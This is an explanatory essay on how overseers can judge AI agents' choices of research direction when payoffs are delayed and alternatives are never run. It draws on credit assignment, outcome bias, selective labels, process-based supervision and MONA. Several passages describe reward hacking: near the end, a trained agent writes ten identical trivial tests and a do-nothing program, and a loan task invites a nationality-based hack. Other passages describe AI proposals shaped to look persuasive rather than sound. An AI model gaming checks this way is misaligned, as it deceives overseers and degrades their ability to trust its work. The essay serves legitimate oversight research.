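# Supervising choices of research direction whose payoff is delayed and whose alternatives are never run

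## What an overseer cannot see when approving a research direction

A research direction is a line of work chosen over others, and choosing it commits time and money before anyone knows what the work is worth. Researchers usually need a supervisor, committee or funding agency to agree to that choice. Here, "overseer" means any person, group or system that approves, rewards or corrects another agent's decisions.

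How well an overseer can do this is an old question in science policy. It now applies to AI as well, because AI agents propose ideas, run experiments and revise their plans with little human help. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, sketch how humans and agents might divide the work in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Early on, humans would set the directions and agents would work within them. Later, agents would also propose directions, and humans would steer and allocate resources much as a funding body does.

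Suppose an agent of this kind proposes three projects to its overseer, who can approve only one. All three concern language models that confidently state falsehoods, and each would take six months and the same computing budget. The first would refine an existing detector of such falsehoods, the second would build a test suite for other teams, and the third would look for a theory of why the falsehoods arise and might well produce nothing. The overseer reads the proposals, finds no mistakes in them, and approves the detector.

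### The result, the rejected projects and luck

The overseer must decide without the result, which will take at least six months and probably longer. A test suite's value depends on whether other teams adopt it, and a theory may matter only when somebody builds on it years later. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) contrasts the search for new possibilities (exploration) with the refinement of what an organisation already does (exploitation), and holds that returns from exploration are "less certain, more remote in time". The returns from basic research differ from those of product development in the same way. March argued that because feedback on refinement arrives sooner and is clearer, an organisation that learns from experience gets better at refinement faster, which makes refinement more rewarding still, until competence in an inferior activity can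 crowd out a superior one. He reasoned from general models of learning, not laboratory records, but the argument clearly applies to research. An overseer who simply rewards whatever has delivered results will see results from the detectors first, and may go on approving detectors.

Waiting cures delay. It does nothing for the two rejected projects. After six months the overseer knows what the detector project yielded and still does not know the counterfactual payoff of the other two, i.e. what each would have produced. Statisticians have a standard notation for this. Write Y(detector) for the value the laboratory would have at the end if it ran the detector project, and Y(theory) for the value if it ran the theory project. The effect of choosing one over the other is the difference

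Y(detector) − Y(theory),

and only one of the two terms ever becomes visible. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference": nobody can observe both values on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. A respectable detector is therefore consistent with a good approval and with an expensive mistake.

Holland described two ways around the problem. What he called the scientific solution is to try one option and then the other on the same object, assuming that the timing makes no difference and that the first trial leaves the object unchanged. This is how people learn what a light switch does. The second assumption rarely suits research, because a laboratory that spends six months on the detector before turning to the theory will have learned from the detector work, if that work was worth doing. The statistical solution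 is to expose some units to one option and others to another, then estimate the average difference. Applied to many laboratories or projects, this could show whether approving refinements tends to produce better results than approving theories, but not whether an overseer made the right choice in a particular case. Holland thought the assumptions behind both solutions were usually untestable.

Luck would make the overseer's decision hard to judge even if the result came at once. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector is certain to be worth 12 units, a successful theory is worth 100, and a failed one is worth nothing. If the theory project has a one in five chance of success, its expected worth is 20 and the overseer should prefer it. If the chance is one in twenty, its expected worth is 5 and the overseer should prefer the detector. An overseer who thinks these two cases equally likely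 approves the theory project, and it fails after half a year. Failure has a probability of 0.95 if the chance of success was one in twenty and 0.80 if it was one in five. The overseer should therefore raise the probability of the one in twenty case from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent. Five independent failures of comparable projects would raise it to about 70 per cent, but would take two and a half years if the laboratory ran the projects in sequence.

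People generally do not update this cautiously. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates the relevant probabilities and asked them to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. The sample was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case in a preregistered study with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count (0.64, with a wide margin of error). These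 were lay people judging surgery, so the size of the effect may differ for research managers, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to vanish.

Baron and Hershey also found that, in monetary gambles, subjects rated the decision maker's thinking as better when the option *not* chosen turned out badly. So if a rival laboratory runs the rejected theory project and fails, approving the detector will look wiser, whether or not the overseer had a good reason to approve it. The rival's result is only one of the outcomes the project could have had, so it can mislead in the same way as the detector's own result.

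Outcomes are still useful evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that it can be fair to judge a decision partly by its outcome if the decision maker knew things that the judge does not, since a bad result is then some evidence about what the decision maker knew. An AI agent that has read far more experimental logs than its overseer has will often know such things, so a failed project is some evidence that the agent's private reasons for proposing it were poor. Outcomes can also correct beliefs about probabilities over a run of similar decisions, but a laboratory makes few large choices of direction, and they are rarely very similar.

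### Why correct steps do not make a project worth doing

Checking the steps within a project does not show whether a strategy-level choice, meaning a decision about which direction to pursue, continue or drop, was a good one. Once the detector project is under way, an overseer can check whether the code runs, whether the statistical test suits the data, and whether a conclusion follows from the experiment. Each check compares a step with the correct way of doing that step, not the detector project with the test suite or the theory. Every check could therefore come out well in the least valuable of the three projects.

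In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of a language model's solutions to mathematical problems, in order to train a second model to score solutions. A step counted as neutral if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, and as positive if it also made progress towards the solution. In the first phase of labelling, solutions grew one step at a time, continuing from a neutral step when no positive one was available. Many got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that were each reasonable but together made little progress.

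The researchers dealt with this by having the model write whole solutions before anyone labelled them. That is easy with school and competition mathematics, but an overseer of research cannot ask for three finished six-month projects before deciding which to approve. The labellers also knew the correct final answer to each problem. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), annotators doing a similar job had a reference solution. They had to mark the first major mistake, and the definition of a mistake included any step that would have to be undone before the correct solution could be reached. This required them to judge a step's direction as well as its correctness. The reference solution made that judgement feasible, but an overseer choosing between research projects has nothing comparable to consult.

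Judging projects by correctness also biases the choice between them. Uesato and colleagues point out that a model trained to maximise the judged correctness of its steps so far will typically choose the next step least likely to introduce a mistake. In research, such a rule would favour the detector regardless of its value, because refining something that already works offers fewer chances for error than looking for a theory.

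### Supervision by outcomes and approval by process

There are two broad ways to supervise an agent. Outcome-based supervision judges or trains it by the results of its actions. Process-based approval judges or trains it by whether each step looks sound when the agent takes it, without using the results. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) puts the distinction more formally. Outcome supervision reveals only the total reward for a complete sequence of actions, while process supervision provides a reward at every step. Excluding results matters because a reviewer can go through a project step by step and still be guided by how it ended. Uesato and colleagues note that a person who rates intermediate steps may really be deferring to the outcomes of those steps.

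Their experiment also shows that similar outcomes can hide differences in reasoning. On grade-school word problems, models trained only on whether the final answer was right gave wrong answers about as often as models trained to imitate human solutions (23.5 against 22.3 per cent). But among the correct answers, 19.8 per cent rested on faulty reasoning in the first group and 11.4 per cent in the second, though these estimates were noisy. A research project can likewise succeed for reasons unconnected with the argument that won it approval. Uesato and colleagues generally recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere. They add that process feedback requires more human understanding of the task. Both kinds of feedback are hard to apply to choices of research direction, because no reliable and complete measure exists and people usually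 understand the task poorly.

The best-known general argument for supervising process rather than outcomes comes from Ought, a research organisation that builds an AI research assistant. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons. First, process-based systems can work on long tasks for which outcome data are expensive or impossible to collect, such as institutional planning and alignment research. Second, a sufficiently capable system trained on measured outcomes will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do what its designers wanted, whereas a system trained on the soundness of its steps gains nothing by corrupting it.

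One of their examples resembles the three projects. An adviser on business decisions could learn from returns, and so come to favour actions that look good in hindsight. Or it could learn to imitate actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who uses AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly. The second design doesn't need results from either the chosen project or the rejected ones.

The argument assumes, as Ought acknowledges, that long tasks can be reduced to short ones that are meaningful on their own. Somebody has to make the reduction, which includes deciding what to do next. Ought treats this decision as one more short task: "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all." On this view, approving the detector is itself a step that a human can assess like any other.

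Choosing the detector as the next project is a short step, but assessing that choice is arguably a long task, because the overseer must estimate what six months on each of the three projects would bring. Ought's own examples tend to leave this comparison out. Ought observes that engineers could expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood. That is a good reason to believe that the telescope would unfold, but not that it was a better use of the money than another instrument. A defender of process-based supervision can reply that the comparison also breaks down into smaller questions, about cost, the record of similar work, and who would use the result. That may be true, but it would take experiments to find out whether the answers add up to an accurate forecast, and Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the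 tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

The claim about gaming also needs a qualification. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes examined a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky, in which auditors rate a small fraction of an AI's proposed steps before anyone carries them out. A later name for the idea refers to "non-myopic approval", an overseer's advance estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. Byrnes objected that the auditor does not see the thinking behind each proposed step, and that such ratings train an AI to produce steps that look better than they are. He was inclined to agree with Karnofsky that this habit is not the sort that leads to losing control of the system. It is still the relevant fault when choosing research directions, because a proposal that is merely persuasive can win six months of a laboratory's work, and nothing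 later will expose it if the overseer never consults results.

Few overseers will keep results out of their judgments. Ought concedes that one can almost always do better on any single measure by optimising for it directly, and a commenter on Ought's post doubted that the people who maintain a process-based system would resist the pressure to do so. The overseer who approved the detector will see how it turned out and will read the next three proposals with that in mind.

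Methods of supervision differ in how they deal with the projects that nobody ran. A laboratory with enough money could run the theory project alongside the detector and compare them. It could instead try to predict the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) suggests "research outcome forecasters" that would pick out promising ideas before anyone runs a long experiment. Or the laboratory could judge the proposal on its reasons alone, as Ought advocates. Any evidence that an overseer can supervise choices of direction should therefore be assessed by whether the method runs the missing alternative, predicts its results, or does without it.

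## Theory: giving credit to a choice whose alternatives were never run

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from rewards that often arrive only after a long run of decisions. Working out how much each decision contributed to a reward is called credit assignment. An overseer who reviews a past decision to approve a research direction has the same problem, usually with far less data.

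### The value of a choice as a difference

The usual measure of what a choice contributed is its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here s is the state (the situation in which the agent chooses), and a is the action it takes. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes a in s and then carries on as usual. V(s) is the expected total reward from s before the agent has chosen, with each possible action weighted by how often the agent takes it in s. If the advantage is positive, a is better than what the agent does on average in s.

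In the example of the three projects, the detector was worth 12 units. The theory project was worth 100 with a probability of either one in five or one in twenty, which averages out to an expected value of 12.5. Let the test suite be worth 8. If the overseer approves detectors 60 per cent of the time and each of the other kinds 20 per cent, then V(s) is 0.6 × 12 + 0.2 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.3. The advantage is 0.7 for the detector, 1.2 for the theory project and −3.3 for the test suite. If the overseer always approved detectors, V(s) would be 12 and the same detector's advantage would be zero, so the advantage depends on the overseer's habits. Comparing two particular projects means subtracting one Q from the other.

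Both terms are averages over luck, whereas Holland's difference concerned what would have happened to one laboratory at one time. Averages are a fairer standard for a decision because no overseer can know the luck in advance, but they are still hard to obtain. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decision-making by language models, points out that assembling a list of correct choices is often impractical and that a list of outcomes measures the wrong thing.

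### Sharing out a delayed reward

Language-model agents now work through long tasks and often receive a single reward at the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, cites a set-up in which software agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (fragments of words) per task. GRPO, a common training method, compares whole attempts at the same task and gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so choosing the right tool counts no more than formatting the output. It therefore reduces credit for good decisions in failed attempts and increases it for useless ones in successful attempts. These errors tend to cancel over enough attempts, but it usually takes more attempts when more decisions share one reward. Zhang adds that a few decisions may account for much of the variation in outcomes, and that people often recognise them only afterwards.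 The choice of a research direction is plausibly such a decision.

The simplest way to handle delay is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step that separates it from the action. A payoff of 100 units in three years counts for 2.3 units now if γ is 0.9 per month, and for 70 if γ is 0.99. Discounting keeps distant, noisy events from dominating the estimate, but it also lowers the value of slow projects, however much they contribute. Related methods give recent actions most of the credit for a reward. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) objects that these methods use time as their only measure of relevance.

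A learned value function makes it possible to give credit before the final reward arrives. The agent estimates V from experience, and a step from state s to state s′ earns

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is any reward received at that step. Leaving discounting aside, if a one-month pilot raises the expected value of the theory project from 12.5 to 30, the pilot earns 17.5 units immediately, perhaps years before anybody has a theory. Zhang describes a close relative called RUDDER, in which a model predicts the final return from an unfinished attempt and each step earns the change in the prediction. A competent progress review does something similar. The credit is only as good as the prediction, though, and the predictor has to learn from finished cases. For a direction that nobody has pursued, there are none.

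Difference rewards compare the actual outcome with the outcome of some default action, such as continuing the laboratory's existing work. This requires either rerunning the situation with the default action or modeling what would have happened. Several recent methods have a language model simulate the attempt without a given turn. Zhang warns that changing the default or the model changes the quantity being estimated. Approval based on simulated outcomes also has a distinct failure mode in training.

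Hindsight credit assignment works backwards from the result. For a given outcome, it compares how often the agent had taken action a with how often the agent takes a in general:

h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s).

Suppose an overseer approves theory projects in 20 per cent of comparable situations, and 60 per cent of breakthroughs follow such an approval. The ratio is then 3, so breakthroughs count triple in the estimated value of approving theory. If only 20 per cent of breakthroughs follow an approval, the ratio is 1, and the choice apparently made no difference. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the method can also adjust the credit of actions the agent did not take. This works because the ratio uses other occasions when the agent chose differently, so an overseer needs enough such occasions.

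Hindsight can also remove some luck from the assessment. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which Alice plays badly but her team wins because her teammate Megan is strong. Ordinary training would make all of Alice's moves more likely. But once Megan's skill is known from the game, it can be included in the baseline, which is the result expected whatever Alice does. Alice then gets almost no credit for the win. This adjustment is legitimate only because Alice's play did not cause Megan's skill. By the same rule, an overseer may discount the detector project's success if another company released a better language model halfway through, but may not discount the help of a gifted researcher who joined because of the project.

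### Going back and choosing differently

The most direct method is to return to the moment of decision, take another action and observe the result. VinePPO, which Zhang also describes, restarts a model's solution to a mathematical problem from an intermediate point, samples several continuations and averages their rewards to estimate V at that point. Restarting is easy because the state is little more than text, but sampling the continuations takes a lot of compute.

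A language model selects each token by combining the probabilities it assigns with random numbers. If an attempt is rerun with a different decision and new random numbers, the two outcomes may differ by chance as well as because of the decision. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) ties the random numbers to positions in the attempt, replaces one turn with an alternative, and reuses the original numbers for everything that follows. If the alternative changes nothing important, the rerun usually ends as the original did, and the decision receives a credit of exactly zero.

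The tests used agents that answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Credits had the wrong sign 21.7 per cent of the time when reruns had fresh luck, and 6.9 per cent when they had shared luck. With shared luck, the smaller of two models reached an average accuracy of 42.7 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for a fresh-luck method that generated as many tokens. In theory, the number of reruns needed to detect an advantage of size Δ grows as 1/Δ² with fresh luck and as 1/Δ with shared luck.

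All of this requires an environment that can be reset. Surio and colleagues had a search tool and a grader that always give the same output for the same input. Difference rewards also require either a reset or a model that replaces it. Discounting, learned value functions and the hindsight methods can work from records alone. Research laboratories must use records because running a project changes the laboratory, which can't then be reset to try an alternative.

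Records sometimes don't show even whether a choice deserves positive or negative credit, as Zhang shows with a small proof. To put it in terms of the three projects, suppose that a laboratory has gifted theorists half the time and that the records omit this. The overseer approves a theory project when the theorists are there and a detector when they aren't, and every approved project succeeds. In one possible case, theory projects would succeed with any staff, while detectors would fail with the theorists. Theory is then the better choice, by half a success per project on average. In another, detectors would succeed with any staff, while theory projects would fail without the theorists, so theory is worse by the same amount. The records are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which is true.

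### An exploratory choice that is right and usually fails

Credit assignment is hardest when an agent tries an option partly to learn from it. Suppose a laboratory has ten months and two possible research directions. Direction A reliably yields 5 units a month. Direction B has a 0.2 probability of yielding 10 units every month and otherwise yields nothing, and one month of work reveals which is the case.

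Staying with A yields 50 units. Trying B first yields an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 units in the first month. For the other nine months, the laboratory continues with B if it works and goes back to A if it does not, which yields an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 units a month. The total is 2 + 9 × 6 = 56, so trying B first is better by 6 units.

Yet B fails four times in five, leaving the laboratory with 45 units and a wasted month; when it succeeds, the laboratory ends up with 100. An overseer who judges by the single result will therefore usually fault the right choice. Repeating the experiment helps less than one might hope, because a laboratory that makes five such choices, all of them correct, still has about a one in three chance of seeing no success.

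The advantage of B comes entirely from the later months. In the first month B is worth 2 on average and A is worth 5, so an overseer who always approves the project with the highest expected payoff in the next month will never try B. With n months left, trying B first is worth 6n − 4 and staying with A is worth 5n, so trying B is better only when more than four months remain. Heavy discounting has the same effect as a short horizon. If γ is below about 0.77 per month, A looks better even with ten months to go. The gain also depends on dropping B if it fails, since a laboratory that stayed with B for all ten months regardless of the first month's result would get only 20 on average. Approving an exploratory project therefore relies partly on someone dropping it promptly if it fails.

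Finally, the overseer needs a reasonable estimate of p, B's chance of success. Over ten months, trying B first is worth 45 + 55p, so it is worthwhile if p exceeds one in eleven. As with the theory project, the overseer can learn little about p from a single failure.

### Credit for exploration in language-model agents

Zhang notes that most current methods do not separate a poor decision from a sensible attempt to gather information that happened to turn out badly. Some recent work tries to reward the information. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave an agent up to three attempts at the same task and had it write a reflection after each failure. An action in one attempt earned credit for the rewards of later attempts as well:

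G₁ = g₁ + γg₂ + γ²g₃,

where g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the returns of the three attempts. With their default γ of 0.6, the first attempt receives 36 per cent of the return of the third.

The researchers compared this agent with one that learned from separate attempts, using the same number of attempts for each update. In the puzzle game MineSweeper, the agent trained across attempts succeeded less often on its first try (44.1 against 52.0 per cent) but much more often within three tries (74.4 against 55.1 per cent). The pattern was the same in a simulated shopping task. In Sokoban, where the player sees the whole board from the start and so has less to find out, the agent did no worse on the first try. An overseer who looked only at first attempts would have rejected the better agent in two of the three environments.

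This is good evidence that credit can reach exploration when every attempt restarts from the same position and the agent receives a clear signal of success. The best discount varied by task, about 0.6 for Sokoban and shopping and 0.9 for MineSweeper, and the researchers found these values by training agents at several discounts and comparing them. Nobody can tune an overseer of research this way. *MAGE* (2026) uses a different reward, the improvement from one attempt to the next. In a plain sum of these improvements, the intermediate scores cancel and only the last attempt's score remains, so an early failure does not lower the total. That seems about right for exploration, provided the last attempt's score is reliable.

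Most training does not reward exploration in this way, and it may narrow what an agent tries. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected return causes this narrowing, even under ideal learning, because the objective weights the reward for each outcome by how often the agent already produces it. This may have happened in an experiment in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), where a language model proposed ideas for improving the training of other models, an automated system carried them out, and the results served as rewards. The average reward rose over training but the maximum did not, so a laboratory that keeps only its best idea would gain little. Ideas whose code failed scored zero, which may have favoured safe proposals.

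Information also has to reach the next decision. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), research agents that could see the record of earlier trials, including failed edits, found 16 improvements in 200 trials. Agents without the record found 3, none in the last 125 trials. The comparison seems to rest on one run of each kind, but the gap is wide. The calculation for direction B likewise assumed that the laboratory would remember what it learned in its first month and act on it.

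### Estimating from past decisions

An overseer who cannot run the alternatives to a choice might still learn from a large archive of past choices. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) tested rules for choosing the next experiment on recommender systems by replaying histories of past experiments. Each rule selected an experiment from the archive and received its recorded result. No rule was consistently ahead across the histories. Replay is also limited because a rule can select only experiments that somebody once decided to run.

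Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The decision under study determines which outcomes anybody observes. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring them. More generally, D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new way of deciding come from the system one hopes to improve.

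If past decisions involved some chance, and the probabilities are on record, the inverse-probability estimator corrects for the selection. It weights each observed outcome by one over the probability of observing it. For n proposals,

estimated average value = (1/n) × Σ Zᵢ Yᵢ / pᵢ,

where Zᵢ is 1 if the overseer approved proposal i and 0 if not, Yᵢ is the value of its result, and pᵢ is the probability that the overseer would approve it. A proposal with a one in ten chance of approval counts ten times if it gets through, because it stands in for nine similar ones that did not.

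Suppose the overseer receives 100 proposals, 50 of them refinements and 50 theories. The overseer approves refinements with probability 0.8 and theories with probability 0.1, and so runs 40 refinements, worth 12 units each on average, and 5 theories, worth 20 each on average. The plain average of these results is 12.9. The weighted estimate is (40 × 12/0.8 + 5 × 20/0.1)/100 = 16, which is the correct average for all 100 proposals if the approved projects are typical of their kind.

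The drawback is that the estimate is noisy. If each theory is worth 100 with probability one in five and otherwise nothing, the five theories produce no success about a third of the time, and the estimate falls to 6. With two successes it rises to 26. Surio and colleagues rerun only some turns and use the same estimator to reweight the resulting credits. They show how the variance grows as the probability of a rerun shrinks, and they set a minimum probability so that every decision has some chance of a rerun.

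The estimator fails if the overseer's probability of approving theories is zero, because the archive then contains no theory results to weight and the formula would divide by zero. The refinements contribute 6 units to the average over all proposals. If a theory can be worth anything from 0 to 100, the theories contribute between 0 and 50, so the average is between 6 and 56, and further years of the same policy will not narrow that range. A committee that ranks proposals and funds the top ten always has this problem, because its approval probabilities are all one or zero. Deliberately adding some chance to the decisions, as funding lotteries do, would avoid it.

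The estimator also assumes that, among proposals with similar records, approval is unrelated to how well they would have turned out. This assumption can fail when an overseer approves a project for reasons that aren't recorded, such as a persuasive conversation. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers judges who see more than the records contain, and derives only limits on the answer, not a single value.

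Having several overseers can help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one decision-maker might approve a case that another turns down. If proposals were assigned to lenient and strict committees more or less at random, the additional projects that the lenient ones approved would provide evidence about what the strict ones reject. They would provide no evidence about ideas that every committee rejects, or that researchers never submit because they expect a refusal.

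### How slowly track records inform

Since an overseer seldom knows a project's chance of success, it is tempting to rely on the record of whoever proposed it. Such records accumulate slowly. Let one chooser of directions succeed 10 per cent of the time and another 15 per cent, which is a large difference in skill. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when the two are equally good, the number of decisions needed from each is roughly

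n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. The middle term measures how much each record varies by luck, and the denominator is the squared difference in skill. At ten major choices a year, 680 decisions take 68 years. Larger differences take less time to detect, and telling 10 from 30 per cent takes about 60 decisions each, or six years.

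Real conditions are mostly worse than the calculation assumes. It treats decisions as independent and equally hard, and it assumes that everyone agrees as soon as a project ends on whether it counts as a success. It also ignores the size of successes. In the earlier example, a chooser who always proposed B would fail more often than one who always proposed A, but would still be the better chooser over ten months. AI agents might complete hundreds of small projects in a short time, but their record on those may be weak evidence of how well they choose large ones.

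### Can judgement about directions be learned anyway?

Experienced scientists seem to acquire a sense of which directions are promising, though none has seen 680 of their own major projects to the end. This suggests an optimistic argument. A researcher, or an AI agent, has an internal estimate of how well things are going and constantly applies it to half-finished work. Real results only need to correct that estimate occasionally, so noisy and partial feedback may be enough. On this view, practice matters more than perfect rewards, and an agent that only executes other people's projects will not learn to choose its own.

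The comparison with scientists is weaker than it looks, because scientists also learn from teachers and from the history of their field, and some who seem to have excellent judgement may have been lucky. But the calculation about track records does not refute the argument either, because it concerns telling two choosers apart by their own results. A learner can pool the results of thousands of choosers and study what the successful projects had in common.

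Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, did this on a large scale. They built about 720,000 pairs of papers, each from the same field and period, with one paper clearly more cited than the other. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper from titles and abstracts. On papers from 2025, after the training period, the accuracy of their largest Qwen3 model rose from 71.7 to 83.1 per cent, where an answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both presentation orders. Accuracy also improved on pairs matched by author and institution, so recognising famous names cannot explain the whole gain. Citations are a noisy measure of a paper's worth, but the models learned something from them that carried over to new work.

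The trained judges have not yet learned to choose between proposals, because an abstract generally describes what the researchers found, which an overseer does not know when approving a project. The problem of selective labels also applies, because projects that were never run, or that failed and went unpublished, have no citations. Training on more papers would reduce the noise but would not add these missing projects. Tong and colleagues also used one of the judges to teach another model to propose ideas. Other language models rated its ideas above those of the untrained version about 80 per cent of the time, but nobody carried the ideas out.

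## Training experiments: approval given before the outcome is known

Tong and colleagues trained their models on old research results, in the form of citations. An overseer can instead rate each proposed action by what it seems likely to lead to, without using results, and train the agent on those ratings. This eases the shortage of data, since a committee might rate 680 proposals in a few months, while a laboratory would need decades to complete 680 major projects. But the agent learns what the overseer expects to be valuable, which may differ from what is valuable.

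### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* later defined the agent as one that maximises V(a), the extent to which the human operator would, on reflection, consider action a to be good. By contrast, an agent that pursues a goal may reach it through actions its overseer would never have endorsed.

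Christiano accepted that this limits performance, because an action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, but he expected mistakes to be milder. An overseer who rates carelessly would merely get careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its overseer and hide this.

The agent's behaviour depends heavily on how the overseer uses the rating scale. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks that a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, the agent drives across, because crossing is very probably the best action and the ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be.

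The same scheme would distort choices of research direction. Suppose the theory project has a one in five chance of success and is worth 20 units on average, compared with 12 for the detector. If the agent expects the overseer to know whether the theory would work, proposing the theory earns an average rating of only 0.2, while proposing the detector earns 0.8. To avoid this, ratings need to reflect how much better one project is than another.

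In 2022 and 2023, Uesato, Lightman and their colleagues applied step-by-step ratings to mathematics. In *MONA* (January 2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that such ratings do not prevent reward hacking, i.e. earning a high score in a way the designer did not want. If training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the agent learns to follow a process that both looks good and scores well at the end, and that process may include undetected cheating. The team's alternative was "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or MONA. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah said they were aiming for agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict.

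### What the agent maximises

In state sᵢ, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a that maximises its present reward plus its expected later rewards, up to the final step T:

π(sᵢ) = argmaxₐ { r(sᵢ, a) + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱr_T] }.

MONA drops the later rewards and adds approval:

π(sᵢ) = argmaxₐ { rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a) }.

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the non-myopic approval, which the overseer gives before the outcome is known. The agent can still learn to follow long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's judgment of each step rather than from the results.

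Suppose that a research agent first chooses a benchmark (a standard test) and then develops a method to be scored on it. The overseer rates an easy benchmark 0.5, and the method later scores 1.0 on it. If the agent chooses a demanding benchmark instead, the overseer rates that choice 0.6 and the method later scores 0.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting adds the rating to the later score, so it favours the easy benchmark by 1.5 to 1.3. MONA compares only the ratings, so it favours the demanding one. The overseer doesn't have to suspect that the easy benchmark is a trick, as long as they rate the demanding one slightly higher.

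Choosing the easy benchmark to score well later would be a multi-step reward hack. Farquhar and colleagues define such a hack as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and needs at least two steps to work.

Their main theorem describes the agent's incentives using a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. The agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts in its training. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards count, and an action affects them by changing the present state, which affects the next state, and so on. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control these and the present state, but training gives it no reason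 to prepare a hack that would increase later rewards.

The theorem doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent could still set up a hack by accident if the steps leading to it happened to earn approval. The agent also still has an incentive to control the approval itself, so it benefits from gaining the overseer's favour.

The paper also proves that MONA can perform well when approval is accurate. If rᴬ equals the future reward that an optimal agent would expect after the action, training produces an optimal agent. If rᴬ equals the future reward that a particular human expert would expect, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert. In both cases rᴵ + rᴬ is Q(s, a), the quantity that credit assignment methods try to estimate from results. MONA therefore moves credit assignment from the training algorithm to the overseer, who has to supply a good estimate of Q before the outcome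 is known.

### Coding, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small tasks. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. A fixed copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model being trained could therefore cheat by writing correct but trivial tests.

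The agent with ordinary training was doing this after about 500 training steps. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, each with the same already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its training score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent scored lower in training and higher on the separate tests. Both agents received the same ratings. The researchers trained each kind of agent ten times. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it otherwise had little left to learn, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

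In the second task, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow agreed with the "correct" decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality agreed with it every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

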